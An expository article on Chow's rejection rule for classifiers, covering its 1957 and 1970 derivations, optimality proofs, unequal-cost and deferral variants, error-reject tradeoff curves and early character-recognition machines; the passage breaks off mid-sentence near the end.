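# Chow's rejection rule and learning to defer

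## Classifiers, posterior probabilities and the option to withhold an answer

Chow's rejection rule is a result in statistical decision theory about when a classifier should give no answer. A classifier assigns an input, such as the scanned image of a printed character, to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Under the rule, the classifier answers with the most probable class if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise withholds its answer. The threshold depends on how bad a withheld answer is compared with a wrong one. C. K. Chow, who worked at the Burroughs Corporation, an American maker of business machines, derived the rule in 1957 for machines that read the characters on checks and similar documents. Two later lines of research build on it. In selective prediction, a system gives no answer on the inputs it would probably get wrong. In learning to defer, it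 passes such inputs to a particular person or a second model, whose mistakes then count too.

### One smudged character

Suppose a machine that reads account numbers scans a smudged character that can only be a 4 or a 9. The machine's designer knows beforehand roughly how often each digit appears on the documents it reads. These frequencies are the prior probabilities. The designer also needs to know how often a printed 4 looks like this particular smudge, and how often a printed 9 does. If 4s and 9s are equally common, and the smudge comes from 7 in every 10,000 printed 4s and 3 in every 10,000 printed 9s, then seven in ten such smudges are 4s. The posterior probabilities, meaning the probabilities of the classes given the observed input, are therefore 0.7 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 9.

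Bayes' theorem does this sum for any number of classes:

P(k | x) = pₖ F(x | k) / Σⱼ pⱼ F(x | j)

Here pₖ is the prior probability of class k, and F(x | k) is the probability of seeing the input x when the true class is k (a probability density, if the measurements are continuous). The denominator adds up the same product over all the classes, so that the posteriors sum to 1. The priors can change which class is the best guess. In documents with three times as many 9s as 4s, the same smudge would come from a 4 only 7 times in 16, so 9 would be the better guess.

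To turn probabilities into a decision, the designer has to assign a loss to each outcome and then compare decisions by their expected loss, which is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0, answering "4" has an expected loss of 0.3 and answering "9" has an expected loss of 0.7. The Bayes classifier makes the decision with the lowest expected loss on every input. It names the most probable class if all errors have the same loss, but may name a different one if they don't. For example, if reading a true 9 as a 4 had a loss of 5 instead of 1, answering "4" would have an expected loss of 1.5, and the machine ought to answer "9" even though 4 is more likely.

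A third option is to withhold an answer, which incurs a loss of c. If every error again incurs the same loss, set here to 1, the lowest expected loss the machine can achieve by answering is 0.3. Withholding is therefore better if c is 0.2, while answering "4" is better if c is 0.4. The two options have equal expected loss when c is 0.3, which is 1 minus the top posterior. Chow's rule therefore has the classifier answer when the top posterior is at least 1 − c and reject otherwise.

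Even when rejection is the right choice, it gives up some correct readings. Rejecting ten smudges like this one prevents three errors but loses seven correct readings.

### Why reading machines withheld answers

Engineers built machines that rejected doubtful characters before anyone had a theory of when they should. Clyde Heasly (1957), in *Character Sensing As An Input To Machine Translation*, described a machine that his company, the Intelligent Machines Research Corporation, had installed to read customers' account numbers from gasoline invoices and punch them into cards. The invoices were carbon impressions, some too faint and some too heavy, so the designers had shaped the ten digits to differ from one another by at least two strokes. One missing or extra stroke therefore produced a shape that matched no digit, and the machine rejected it.

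A rejected digit was more useful than a wrong one because each account number carried an extra digit computed from the others, although Heasly granted that the two might at first look equally useless. In a simplified version of the scheme, the extra digit makes all the digits add up to a multiple of 10, so the number 472 gets a 7, since 4 + 7 + 2 + 7 = 20. If the machine rejects the 4, the remaining digits add up to 16, so the missing one must be a 4. If the machine reads the 4 as a 9, the total is 25, which shows that the number is wrong but not which digit to correct. Many fields had no such protection. On telephone bills, the customer's number was self-checking but the amount paid was not, so clerks had to check the amounts by balancing the punched cards against totals for the whole batch.

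In the early 1950s, the research institute SRI tried photoelectric scanning of checks while developing an accounting machine for the Bank of America. According to SRI's *ERMA and MICR, the Origin of Electronic Banking*, the method worked in the laboratory, but the error and reject rates were both too high for use on checks with cancellation stamps and endorsements over the characters. Magnetic ink solved this problem because the read head does not respond to ordinary ink on top of it. SRI demonstrated the technique to a committee of the American Bankers' Association in July 1956, and it became the standard for the association's members. Numerals in magnetic ink were also the practical application Chow had in mind in 1957.

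Installations handled rejected characters differently. Mary Elizabeth Stevens surveyed the field for the US National Bureau of Standards in *Automatic Character Recognition* (1961). Several systems then under development displayed each unrecognized character to an operator, who keyed in the right one. Stevens noted that designers could often set the threshold high enough to reject every character so ambiguous that a misreading was likely.

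A machine could reject many documents and still save money. Stevens assumed that a keypunch operator earned $4,000 a year and that a buyer spread the price of the machine over five years. A $300,000 machine that took over the work of 50 operators would then break even while rejecting 70 percent of all documents, with 35 operators kept on to type the rejects. Stevens suggested halving such break-even rates for safety, which still allowed a reject rate of 35 percent. These are planning figures, since hardly any customer had operating experience to report in 1961, but they give an idea of how little a rejection could cost compared with a wrong entry that nobody noticed.

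A few years later, in July 1966, the US Social Security Administration began using a large system that worked in much this way, the IBM 1975 Optical Page Reader, to read employers' typewritten wage reports. According to the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter*, when the machine could not identify a character with statistical confidence, it tried again with other sections of its memory and with altered decision settings. Passages it still set aside because of strikeovers or other flaws went to the manual card-punch operation that handled the handwritten reports.

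### Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970

None of this established where a designer should put the threshold, or whether a threshold on some other quantity would work better. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (December 1957) begins with a simple recognizer that compares the signal from the read head with a stored pattern for each character and picks the best match. It can also reject a signal, for example whenever the second-best match exceeds a preset fraction of the best. But that fraction has no stated connection to how serious an error is or how common each character is.

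Chow treated recognition as a problem in the theory of statistical decisions, which the mathematician Abraham Wald had set out in a 1950 book. The machine either names a character or rejects the input, and the designer assigns a cost to every combination of true character and decision. Some misreadings can cost more than others. In Chow's example, mistaking a four for a nine may do more harm than mistaking it for an asterisk. Chow required only that a misreading cost more than a rejection, and a rejection more than a correct reading. He added that a misreading would usually cost much more than a rejection, because undetected errors were the most serious consideration in designing such a machine.

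The paper gives the solution as a circuit diagram. When all errors cost the same, each character has a channel whose output is the character's prior probability times the probability of the observed signal given that character. For the smudge above, the outputs of the "4" and "9" channels are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3. A separate "rejection channel" adds up all these outputs and multiplies the sum by a constant β between 0 and 1. A comparison circuit selects the largest output, and the machine rejects if that output comes from the rejection channel. If β is 0.8, the rejection channel's output is 0.8 on the same scale, which is greater than 0.7, so the machine rejects the smudge. Chow showed how β follows from the costs. When an error costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0, β is 1 − c, and the circuit implements the rule exactly. Chow proves in an appendix that no other rule with the same reject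 rate makes fewer errors.

Chow did not expect many people to build the optimum system, because it would quite often be too expensive and realistic statistics on printing defects and noise were hard to get. It would instead serve as an ideal on which engineers could model actual circuits.

Chow had moved to IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center by January 1970, when the second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, appeared. The paper states the rule more compactly, rejecting an input when its largest posterior probability is less than 1 − t, where the threshold t equals the rejection cost on the scale used above. Its new contribution was a theory of how the error rate falls as the reject rate rises. Chow cited the 1957 paper for the rule itself and its detailed proof.

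Later accounts nevertheless tend to date the rule from 1970. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace its study to that year, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with proposing the model in which rejection has a cost. Both the rule and the cost model are in Chow's 1957 paper. Others knew of that paper too, since the journal *Matematika* published it in Russian, as Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1959). The most likely reason for the confusion is that the 1970 version is easier to quote, because it has one threshold and one inequality where the earlier paper has channels and weights.

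*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) makes the larger claim that this work by Chow first brought Bayesian decision theory into pattern recognition. The theory came from others. Besides Wald, Chow cited David Middleton and David Van Meter, who had applied the same ideas to detecting signals in noise.

### Rejection, abstention and deferral

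Rejection and abstention both mean that the classifier assigns no class to the input, whatever happens to the input afterwards. The lecture slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* define rejection as refusing to assign a class, "possibly" with a further look by another system or a human supervisor. For example, a bank could scan a rejected check again, give it to a clerk or return it to the customer. Deferral is narrower because a particular expert, usually a person, decides in the classifier's place, and the expert's decision is the final answer, right or wrong.

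Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for rejecting an input. One is ambiguity, as with the smudge that could be either of two known characters. The other is novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, as when a machine built for digits scans a coffee stain. Chow's theory deals only with ambiguity, because it assumes that every input is one of the listed characters and that the designer knows how each of them gets distorted.

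Chow's theory covers rejection but not deferral. In the 1970 paper, a rejected pattern goes to exceptional handling, "such as rescan or manual inspection", which the mathematics represents as a single number. The 1957 version is slightly more general because the cost of rejecting may depend on the true character. But the designer still fixes that cost in advance, regardless of how smudged the character is or who inspects it. Neither version accounts for the inspector's errors. If anything, Chow treated the inspector as the standard of truth, since the 1970 paper describes human inspection as the usual way to identify the machine's errors.

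People in the trade knew that this was a simplification. Heasly remarked that card-punch operators were not perfect either. In the survey for the National Bureau of Standards, Stevens listed their typical mistakes, including transposed characters and skipped lines, and considered them harder to check than a machine's errors, which tended to be systematic, such as an O for a Q or an 8 for a B.

A fixed cost can account for such mistakes on average, which is sometimes good enough. Suppose an inspector's time costs 0.05 per character, and two kinds of smudge are equally common. The machine's top posterior is 0.7 on both, but the inspector misreads one in ten of the first kind and three in ten of the second. Inspection then costs 0.15 on the first kind and 0.35 on the second, or 0.25 on average. With c set to 0.25, Chow's rule sends both kinds to the inspector, because 0.7 is less than 0.75.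 But the machine's answer costs 0.30 on the second kind, so sending the inspector only the first kind lowers the average cost from 0.25 to 0.225. The designer has to know how often the inspector misreads each kind to find that saving.

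## Chow's rule and the proof that it is optimal

Let m(x) be the top posterior, meaning the largest of the posterior probabilities P(k | x) for an input x. With costs of 1 for an error and c for a rejection, as before, Chow's rule is:

- if m(x) ≥ 1 − c, answer with the most probable class;
- if m(x) < 1 − c, reject.

Authors differ on whether to reject inputs that fall exactly on the boundary. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) answer them in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, while Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) reject them in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. Both versions are optimal because answering and rejecting have the same expected loss there.

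### The proof, one input at a time

Hjort's *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (1986) gives a short proof. If the classifier names class k, it is right with probability P(k | x), so its expected loss is 1 − P(k | x). Naming the most probable class minimizes this, giving an expected loss of 1 − m(x). Rejecting gives a loss of c whatever the true class is. The lowest achievable expected loss on this input is therefore the smaller of 1 − m(x) and c. Chow's rule always achieves it, because it names the most probable class when m(x) ≥ 1 − c, which is the same condition as 1 − m(x) ≤ c, and rejects otherwise.

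Over all inputs, a rule's expected cost is its error rate plus c times its reject rate, E + cR. This equals the average of its expected costs on the individual inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. The decision on one input doesn't affect the cost of any other, so a rule that achieves the lowest expected cost on every input also achieves the lowest average. Choosing randomly between two decisions can't improve on this, because the expected cost of doing so lies between the expected costs of the two decisions.

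By the same comparison, making the wrong choice on x raises the expected loss by the difference between 1 − m(x) and c, which is small near the threshold. With c at 0.2, rejecting an input whose top posterior is 0.81 adds only 0.01, while rejecting one whose top posterior is 0.99 adds 0.19.

Chow's rule also doesn't require exact posteriors. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that when c is 0.2, the decision is the same whether the top posterior is 0.88 or 0.96. The classifier only has to identify the most probable class and determine whether its posterior is above or below 0.8.

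### Converting real costs to c

Real costs come in cents or minutes, and even a correct answer usually costs something. Chow's 1970 paper, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted together with the 1957 one in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), handles this with three raw costs: W_e for an error, W_r for a rejection and W_c for a correct answer. Answering with the most probable class then has an expected cost of

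m(x) W_c + (1 − m(x)) W_e = W_c + (1 − m(x)) (W_e − W_c).

Answering is at least as good as rejecting when this is no more than W_r. Subtracting W_c from both sides and dividing by W_e − W_c turns that condition into

1 − m(x) ≤ (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

The right-hand side is c, which measures how much worse a rejection is than a correct answer, as a fraction of how much worse an error is than a correct answer.

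Suppose a correct reading costs 1 cent of machine time, a rejected one costs 5 cents including the clerk's time, and an undetected error costs 41 cents. Then c is 4/40, or 0.1, and the machine should answer only when it is at least 90 percent sure. If an error cost 81 cents instead, c would be 0.05. Adding the same amount to all three costs, or converting them to another currency, leaves c unchanged.

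Designers do not always know these costs well enough to calculate c. Hjort called c a "safety threshold" that the user of the classifier should in principle specify. In practice, according to Hjort, people usually tried a couple of values on examples whose classes they knew, estimated the resulting error and reject rates, and then chose one.

### When rejecting is never worthwhile

Chow's requirement that an error cost more than a rejection, and a rejection more than a correct answer, puts the rejection cost c between 0 and 1, but a classifier with c in that range may still never reject an input. With n classes, the posteriors add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/n, and the expected cost of answering with the most probable class is at most 1 − 1/n. It reaches that maximum when all n classes are equally likely. If c is above the maximum, rejecting always costs more than answering, so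 the rule answers every input. The maximum is 0.5 for two classes, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for the ten digits.

With three or more classes, it can therefore be optimal to give an answer that is probably wrong. Suppose the posteriors are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Naming the first class has an expected loss of 0.55, which is the probability that it is wrong. The rule rejects this input at c = 0.5 but answers at c = 0.6, because rejecting would then have the higher loss.

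Ramaswamy and colleagues illustrate the three-class case with a triangle. Each point represents one combination of posteriors, and each corner represents certainty about one class. At c = 1/3, the classifier answers only in a small triangle at each corner and rejects in the other two thirds of the area. At c = 1/2, it answers only if one class has at least half the probability, and it rejects in the middle quarter of the triangle. At c = 3/5, it rejects only in a twenty-fifth of the area, around the center. These shares of the area are not reject rates, since most real inputs may well lie near the corners.

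The rule is also harder to carry out when the cost c is above 1/2. When c is below 1/2, at most one class can have a posterior of 1 − c or more, so a program can check the classes in any order and stop at the first that qualifies. At c = 0.6, posteriors of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 give two classes that reach the required 0.4, and the program has to find the larger. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this makes problems with c above 1/2 fundamentally more difficult. Charoenphakdee and colleagues consider only c below 1/2, which suits applications where the aim is to avoid harmful mistakes.

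### The fewest errors for a given reject rate

A designer may know what share of the inputs the clerks can handle but not what a rejection costs. The designer can then choose a threshold t so that rejecting every input whose top posterior is below 1 − t gives the permitted reject rate. No other rule with the same reject rate has a lower error rate, so Chow's rule is optimal in this setting too.

Part of this follows from the first proof. When c equals t, Chow's rule has the lowest possible value of E + cR, so no other rule with the same reject rate R can have a lower error rate E. By the same reasoning, no other rule with the same error rate can have a lower reject rate, which is how Chow defined an optimum rule in 1970.

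The appendix to Chow's 1957 paper proves the result without using costs. It starts from an arbitrary rule that rejects the same share of inputs as Chow's rule, and improves it in two steps. The first step keeps the same rejections but assigns every accepted input to its most probable class, which cannot increase the error rate.

The second step compares the rejected inputs. Let A be the set of inputs that Chow's rule rejects and the rival answers, and B the set that the rival rejects and Chow's rule answers. Since the two reject rates are equal, an input is as likely to fall in A as in B. Every input in A has a top posterior below 1 − t, and every input in B has one of at least 1 − t. The rival is therefore right less often on A than Chow's rule is on B, and the two rules act the same on all other inputs. So Chow's rule gives at least as many correct answers and, with the same reject rate,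 makes no more errors. For example, if A and B each contain 1,000 inputs, with top posteriors of 0.6 in A and 0.9 in B, the expected number of errors is 400 for the rival on A and 100 for Chow's rule on B. The appendix also covers rivals that reject some inputs only part of the time.

Sometimes no threshold gives exactly the permitted reject rate. In one example in Chow's 1970 paper, all the ambiguous inputs have the same top posterior, so any threshold rejects either all of them or none. To reject half of them, the machine would have to choose at random which ones. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* builds this random choice into the rule, which then meets any reject rate exactly.

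The error rate in this result is an average over all the classes, so it can be low even if the machine nearly always gets one class wrong. If 7s make up one character in a hundred, misreading every one of them adds only one percentage point to the error rate. Hjort and Jon Helgeland therefore looked for the rule that gives the most correct answers while keeping the errors in each class within that class's own limit. Their solution gives each class k a weight λₖ in addition to its prior probability pₖ. The classifier computes (pₖ + λₖ) F(x | k) for every class and rejects if the largest of these is less than Σⱼ λⱼ F(x | j). If the weights are nonnegative and the resulting rule meets every limit exactly, no rule within the limits gives more correct answers. Chow's rule is the special case in which every weight is the same multiple of the class's prior. Hjort and Helgeland warned that finding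 the right weights is not trivial.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses an exchange argument much like Chow's for two classes with separate error limits. The argument starts with any rule that meets the limits and builds a new rule that assigns the same share of inputs to each class. The new rule gives class 1 the inputs with the highest posterior for class 1, and class 2 those with the lowest. Neither error rate can rise as a result.

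### The rule for unequal costs

When errors differ in seriousness, Chow's 1957 rule works from the designer's full list of costs. Let w(i, j) be the cost of decision j when the true class is i, with j = 0 for rejection. On input x, decision j then has the expected cost

Σᵢ w(i, j) P(i | x),

and the classifier takes the decision for which this is smallest. The proof is the same as before, because the cheapest decision on every input again gives the lowest average. In Chow's circuit for this rule, the comparison stage therefore picks the smallest output instead of the largest.

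A screening program can clear a patient, flag the patient as ill, or send the case to a doctor for review. Suppose the loss is 10 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm, 0.5 for a review and 0 for a correct decision. If the probability of disease is p, clearing the patient has an expected loss of 10p and flagging has an expected loss of 1 − p. Clearing has a lower expected loss than review when p is below 0.05, and flagging does when p is above 0.5. Between those values, review has the lowest expected loss.

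| Probability of disease | Cost of clearing | Cost of flagging | Cost of review | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Clear |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Flag |

A single confidence threshold cannot reproduce this table. When p is 0.10, review is the best decision, even though the program's confidence that the patient is healthy is 90 percent. When p is 0.60, the program should flag the case without review, even though its confidence that the patient is ill is only 60 percent. Any threshold low enough to allow an answer at 60 percent confidence would also allow the program to clear the first patient without review. With two classes, the equal-cost rule always has symmetric cut-offs at c and 1 − c, so it can't produce cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.5.

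*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* gives general formulas for the confidence each answer requires, which is 1 minus the ratio of the rejection cost to the cost of getting that answer wrong. Here that is 1 − 0.5/10, or 95 percent, for clearing a patient, and 1 − 0.5/1, or 50 percent, for flagging one. The formulas also give a limit on the rejection cost, above which review is never worthwhile. The limit is the product of the two error costs divided by their sum, here 10/11, or about 0.91. A program without the option of review would switch from clearing to flagging at a disease probability of 1/11, where both answers have an expected cost of 10/11. Its expected cost is lower at every other probability, so a review that costs more than 10/11 would always be worse than answering. If both errors cost 1, the limit is 1/2, as in the equal-cost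 rule for two classes.

*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, describes a closely related scheme in medicine, the "decision threshold model" that Pauker and colleagues published in 1980. When the probability of disease is below a "test threshold", it is too low to justify even a test. Above a "treatment threshold", the doctor can start treatment without testing. Between the two thresholds, the doctor investigates further.

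### What the proofs assume

Both proofs assume that the designer knows the true posterior probabilities. A classifier's reported confidence can replace the posterior only if it equals the posterior or at least falls on the same side of the threshold as the posterior. Hjort wrote that the class densities, the F(x | k) in Bayes' theorem, are almost always unknown, and called the optimal rules "Platonian ideals" for practical methods to approximate.

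The proofs also assume that every input belongs to one of the listed classes, so Bayes' theorem divides all the probability among them. Suppose a digit reader scans a stain that has a one-in-a-billion chance of arising from a printed 8 and a one-in-a-trillion chance from each of the other digits. If all ten digits are equally common, the posterior for 8 is 0.99, and the reader will answer "8". Since a threshold on the top posterior can't detect such inputs, Hjort added a separate decision for them, "OUT".

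The single threshold also requires costs to be uniform within each kind of outcome, so all errors must have the same cost, regardless of the true and predicted classes, and all correct answers must have the same cost. The rule for unequal costs does not have this requirement. The proof for a fixed reject rate uses no costs, but it weights all errors equally.

The cost of rejection must also be the same for every input. Even the unequal-cost rule assigns the same rejection cost to two inputs with the same posteriors, although a clerk might read one at a glance and need time to work out the other.

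Finally, the proof assumes that the classifier decides each input separately and that the loss from rejecting one input does not depend on what happens to the others. Otherwise, choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss on each input may not give the lowest average loss. Heasly's self-checking account numbers violate this condition because the extra digit can restore one rejected digit but not two in the same number.

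## The tradeoff between errors and rejections

Chow's rule makes the fewest errors possible at any given reject rate, but a designer also needs to know how many errors a given number of rejections will prevent. The error-reject curve shows this for a particular machine by plotting the error rate E against the reject rate R as the threshold t changes. Engineers were already using such curves to compare recognition methods when Chow took up the subject in 1970, and the curves had also proved useful in designing the IBM 1975 page reader. According to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), they are still a common way to present the performance of a classifier that can reject. Chow added a set of relations between the two rates that hold for every machine that follows the rule with the true posterior probabilities, however its classes are distributed.

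### How the error rate follows from the reject rate

Raising t from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the minimum top posterior for an answer from 0.9 to 0.8. The machine still answers every input it answered before and may answer others. As t rises, the reject rate R(t) therefore never increases and the error rate E(t) never decreases. At t = 0, the machine answers only when it is certain, so it makes no errors. With n classes, it answers everything once t reaches 1 − 1/n.

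Every answered input has a probability of error of at most t, so E(t) is at most t times the share of inputs answered. Both E(t) and the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered inputs, are therefore at most t. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, give a matching limit on rejections. Each rejected input would have had a probability of error above t if answered, so the reject rate is at most 1/t times the error rate without rejection. If a machine gets 2 percent of inputs wrong when it has to answer them all, a threshold of 0.1 will make it reject at most 20 percent.

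Chow's main result comes from lowering the threshold by a small step, from t to t − Δt. The inputs that the machine now rejects, but answered before, all have a probability of error between t − Δt and t. If they make up a share ΔR of all inputs, the error rate falls by about t ΔR. Repeating the step until the threshold reaches 0 removes every error, so the error rate at t is the sum of all these reductions. As the steps become smaller, the sum becomes an integral:

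E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s)

The variable s ranges over the thresholds from 0 to t, and the minus sign appears because R falls as the threshold rises. The formula contains no class densities and no count of errors, so the reject rates at all thresholds up to t are enough to determine the error rate at t, a relation Chow found "somewhat unexpected".

The slope of the error-reject curve, dE/dR, is therefore −t. As the threshold comes down from its maximum, the machine rejects the most ambiguous inputs first. With two classes, its answers to these are wrong almost half the time, so rejecting 100 of them prevents almost 50 errors. When the threshold has come down to 0.05, another 100 rejections prevent only about 5 errors and give up about 95 correct answers. The curve therefore falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A designer whose rejection cost is c should keep lowering the threshold until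 one more rejection prevents only c errors on average, which happens at t = c.

Integrating by parts gives the total cost at that threshold:

E(c) + cR(c) = ∫₀ᶜ R(s) ds

On a graph of the reject rate against the threshold, the cost is the area under the curve from 0 to c. The area under the whole curve is the error rate without rejection, so the area to the right of c is how much the option to reject reduces the cost.

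### A normal and a uniform example

Chow illustrated these relations with two equally common classes and a single measurement that follows a normal distribution in each class, with the same standard deviation. Suppose the two means are two standard deviations apart. A machine that answers every input chooses the class with the nearer mean. It is wrong when a measurement falls more than one standard deviation from its own class's mean toward the other mean, which happens 15.9 percent of the time.

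At t = 0.2, the machine answers only when one class is at least four times as probable as the other. For these distributions, the odds reach four to one ½ ln 4, or about 0.69, standard deviations from the midpoint between the means. The machine rejects the 33.4 percent of inputs that fall closer to the midpoint. An error now requires a measurement at least 1.69 standard deviations from the mean of its own class, so the error rate falls to 4.5 percent. The table gives the rates at other thresholds, and its last column compares each row with the one above.

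| Threshold t | Reject rate | Error rate | Selective risk | Errors prevented per 100 additional rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | – |
| 0.40 | 9.8% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 45 |
| 0.30 | 20.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% | 35 |
| 0.20 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 25 |
| 0.10 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 15 |
| 0.05 | 67.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 7 |

With a rejection cost of 0.2, the total cost at t = 0.2 is 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.334, or about 0.112, compared with 0.159 without rejection. The cost falls by much less than the error rate because the classifier would have answered about two thirds of the rejected inputs correctly. The selective risk is 6.8 percent, below the guaranteed limit of 20 percent, because most answered inputs are far from the threshold.

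The effect of a given threshold depends on how much the classes overlap. If the means are four standard deviations apart, t = 0.2 rejects 4 percent of inputs and reduces the error rate from 2.3 to 0.9 percent. If they are one standard deviation apart, it rejects 78 percent.

In Chow's other example, all the ambiguous inputs have the same top posterior, so the tradeoff has no intermediate points. The classes are again equally common, but the measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for the first class and anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5 for the second. Only measurements between 0.5 and 1 are ambiguous. They make up 3/8 of all inputs, and each belongs to the first class with probability 2/3. If t is above 1/3, the machine assigns them all to the first class and is wrong on a third of them, so E = 1/8 and R = 0. If t is below 1/3, it rejects them all, so E = 0 and R = 3/8.

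The integral also applies here. The reject rate drops from 3/8 to 0 in one jump at t = 1/3, so the error rate is 1/3 × 3/8 = 1/8. Rejecting a random half of the ambiguous inputs gives E = 1/16 and R = 3/16, halfway along the straight line between the two original points.

### Estimating errors without labels

Someone has to inspect a machine's output to find its errors, which is slow and expensive on a large sample, but the machine can count its own rejections. Chow therefore proposed running the machine on unlabeled characters, recording the reject rate at each threshold and using the integral to calculate the error rate from those records. In the normal example, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 1,294 rejections per 10,000 inputs. Each of these inputs has a probability of error between 0.2 and 0.3, so the machine would have made between 259 and 388 errors on them. The exact figure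 is about 320, and smaller steps in the threshold would give a closer estimate.

Adding up 1 − m(x), the probability of error, over the inputs that the machine answers gives the same estimate without changing the threshold. If the machine answers three characters with top posteriors of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, the expected number of errors is 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.40, or 0.51. *Optimum Tradeoff Between Class-Selective Rejection Error and Average Number of Classes* (Ha, 1997) extends Chow's relation to classifiers that can rule out some classes and return a short list of the rest. The error rate can again be found from unlabeled inputs, this time by counting the classes that the classifier rejects.

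Chow also suggested using the error-reject curve to check a designer's assumptions about the class distributions. Designers commonly assumed some form for these distributions, such as the normal, and fitted its parameters to the data. If the curve calculated from the assumed distributions differs from the measured one, the model needs revising.

Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell turned this suggestion into statistical tests in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (1972). Their tests need only the values of 1 − m(x) on a sample of unlabeled inputs. The simplest compares the average of these values with the error rate the model predicts. A chi-square test divides the possible values into intervals and compares the number of inputs in each interval with the predicted number. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions.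 It takes the most computation but is almost certainly the best of the three at detecting a wrong model. If the predicted distribution is too hard to calculate, the designer can generate artificial inputs from the model and compare the real inputs with them.

A model can pass all these tests and still be badly wrong, because unlabeled inputs carry no information about which class is which. If a designer accidentally swaps the labels for 4 and 9, every input still has the same top posterior as under the correct model. The tests therefore detect no problem, even though the machine misclassifies nearly every 4 and 9.

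If the model is right, though, Fukunaga and Kessell showed that averaging 1 − m(x) over unlabeled inputs estimates the error rate more precisely than counting errors on the same number of labeled inputs. They acknowledged that this may seem paradoxical, and explained that an error count reduces each input to 0 or 1, while 1 − m(x) distinguishes a doubtful answer from a nearly certain one. With N test inputs and an error rate of E without rejection, the estimate from counting errors has a variance of E(1 − E)/N. Averaging 1 − m(x) instead reduces the variance by at least E/(nN), where n is the number of classes. In the normal example, the variance falls from 0.134/N to at most 0.054/N, so counting errors would require at least 2.4 times as many inputs to be equally precise. Fukunaga and Kessell recommended the method for simulations of complicated models, where the designer generates the inputs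 and can calculate their posteriors exactly.

In practice, designers have to estimate the distributions from labeled examples, called design samples. For two normally distributed classes with equal covariances, Fukunaga and Kessell calculated average error-reject curves for machines that take 5, 20 or 100 measurements of each input. At a given separation between the classes, the curve depended almost entirely on the ratio of design samples per class to measurements. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that this ratio must be at least 10 for performance to come reasonably close to the optimum. A machine that takes 20 measurements would therefore need about 200 examples of each class.

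They also simulated classes with unequal covariances, using distributions based on eight measurements of the letters A and B. For each ratio of design samples to measurements, they estimated the parameters 25 times and classified 2,000 new inputs each time. Good results required somewhat more design samples than before. A more serious problem for Chow's proposal was that the error rate calculated from the rejections was far lower than the actual one. This is probably because a model fitted to a small sample also fits the sample's chance variations, which makes the classes look farther apart than they are. The top posteriors are then too high, so the calculated error rate is too low. Lachenbruch and Mickey had warned of a similar bias in 1968. They found that the error rate a normal model predicts from its own estimated parameters can be much too low if the sample is small.

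Chow's method therefore works without labels only when the posteriors are already accurate, and a designer needs labels to check this. In a 1973 paper, *Nonparametric Bayes Error Estimation Using Unclassified Samples*, Fukunaga and Kessell noted that Chow had given no results for unknown distributions, and they proposed a method that uses labeled design samples without assuming any form for the distributions. In its simplest version, for two classes, the designer finds the two design samples most similar to each unlabeled test input and scores the input 1/2 if their labels differ and 0 if they agree.

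Let p be the probability that the best possible classifier would be wrong on this input. With enough design samples, the two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected score is p(1 − p), which is between p/2 and p because p is at most 1/2. If the labels differ for one test input in five, the average score is 0.1, so the lowest achievable error rate is between 10 and 20 percent. Comparing each input with more neighbors narrows the range.

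Current methods still combine labeled and unlabeled data. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tests one that estimates a classifier's accuracy from 20, 50 or 100 labeled examples and 1,000 unlabeled ones. Other methods still average a classifier's confidence, but *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that models' probabilities are well known to be overconfident. The remedy is to calibrate them first, adjusting them so that, for example, answers given 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. The paper's method makes a separate adjustment for each class, because existing methods do poorly when some classes are much rarer than others, as they often are in medical images.

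### Error-reject curves from the 1992 census conference

In 1992, the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well machines could read isolated handwritten characters. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that 26 organizations returned results from more than 45 systems. The test included 58,646 digits, which 500 high school students had written on forms in class. When the systems had to classify every digit, about half misread fewer than 5 percent.

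Most entrants also submitted a confidence score for each answer. NIST used these scores only to decide which answers to reject first, and it counted errors by checking the remaining answers against the known labels. The curves are therefore direct measurements that do not depend on Chow's integral or on accurate posteriors.

Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, found that one formula fitted nearly all the digit curves for reject rates up to 15 percent, usually to within 3 percent of the measured value. Their "error rate" is the selective risk. Multiplied by the share of inputs answered, it gives Chow's error rate:

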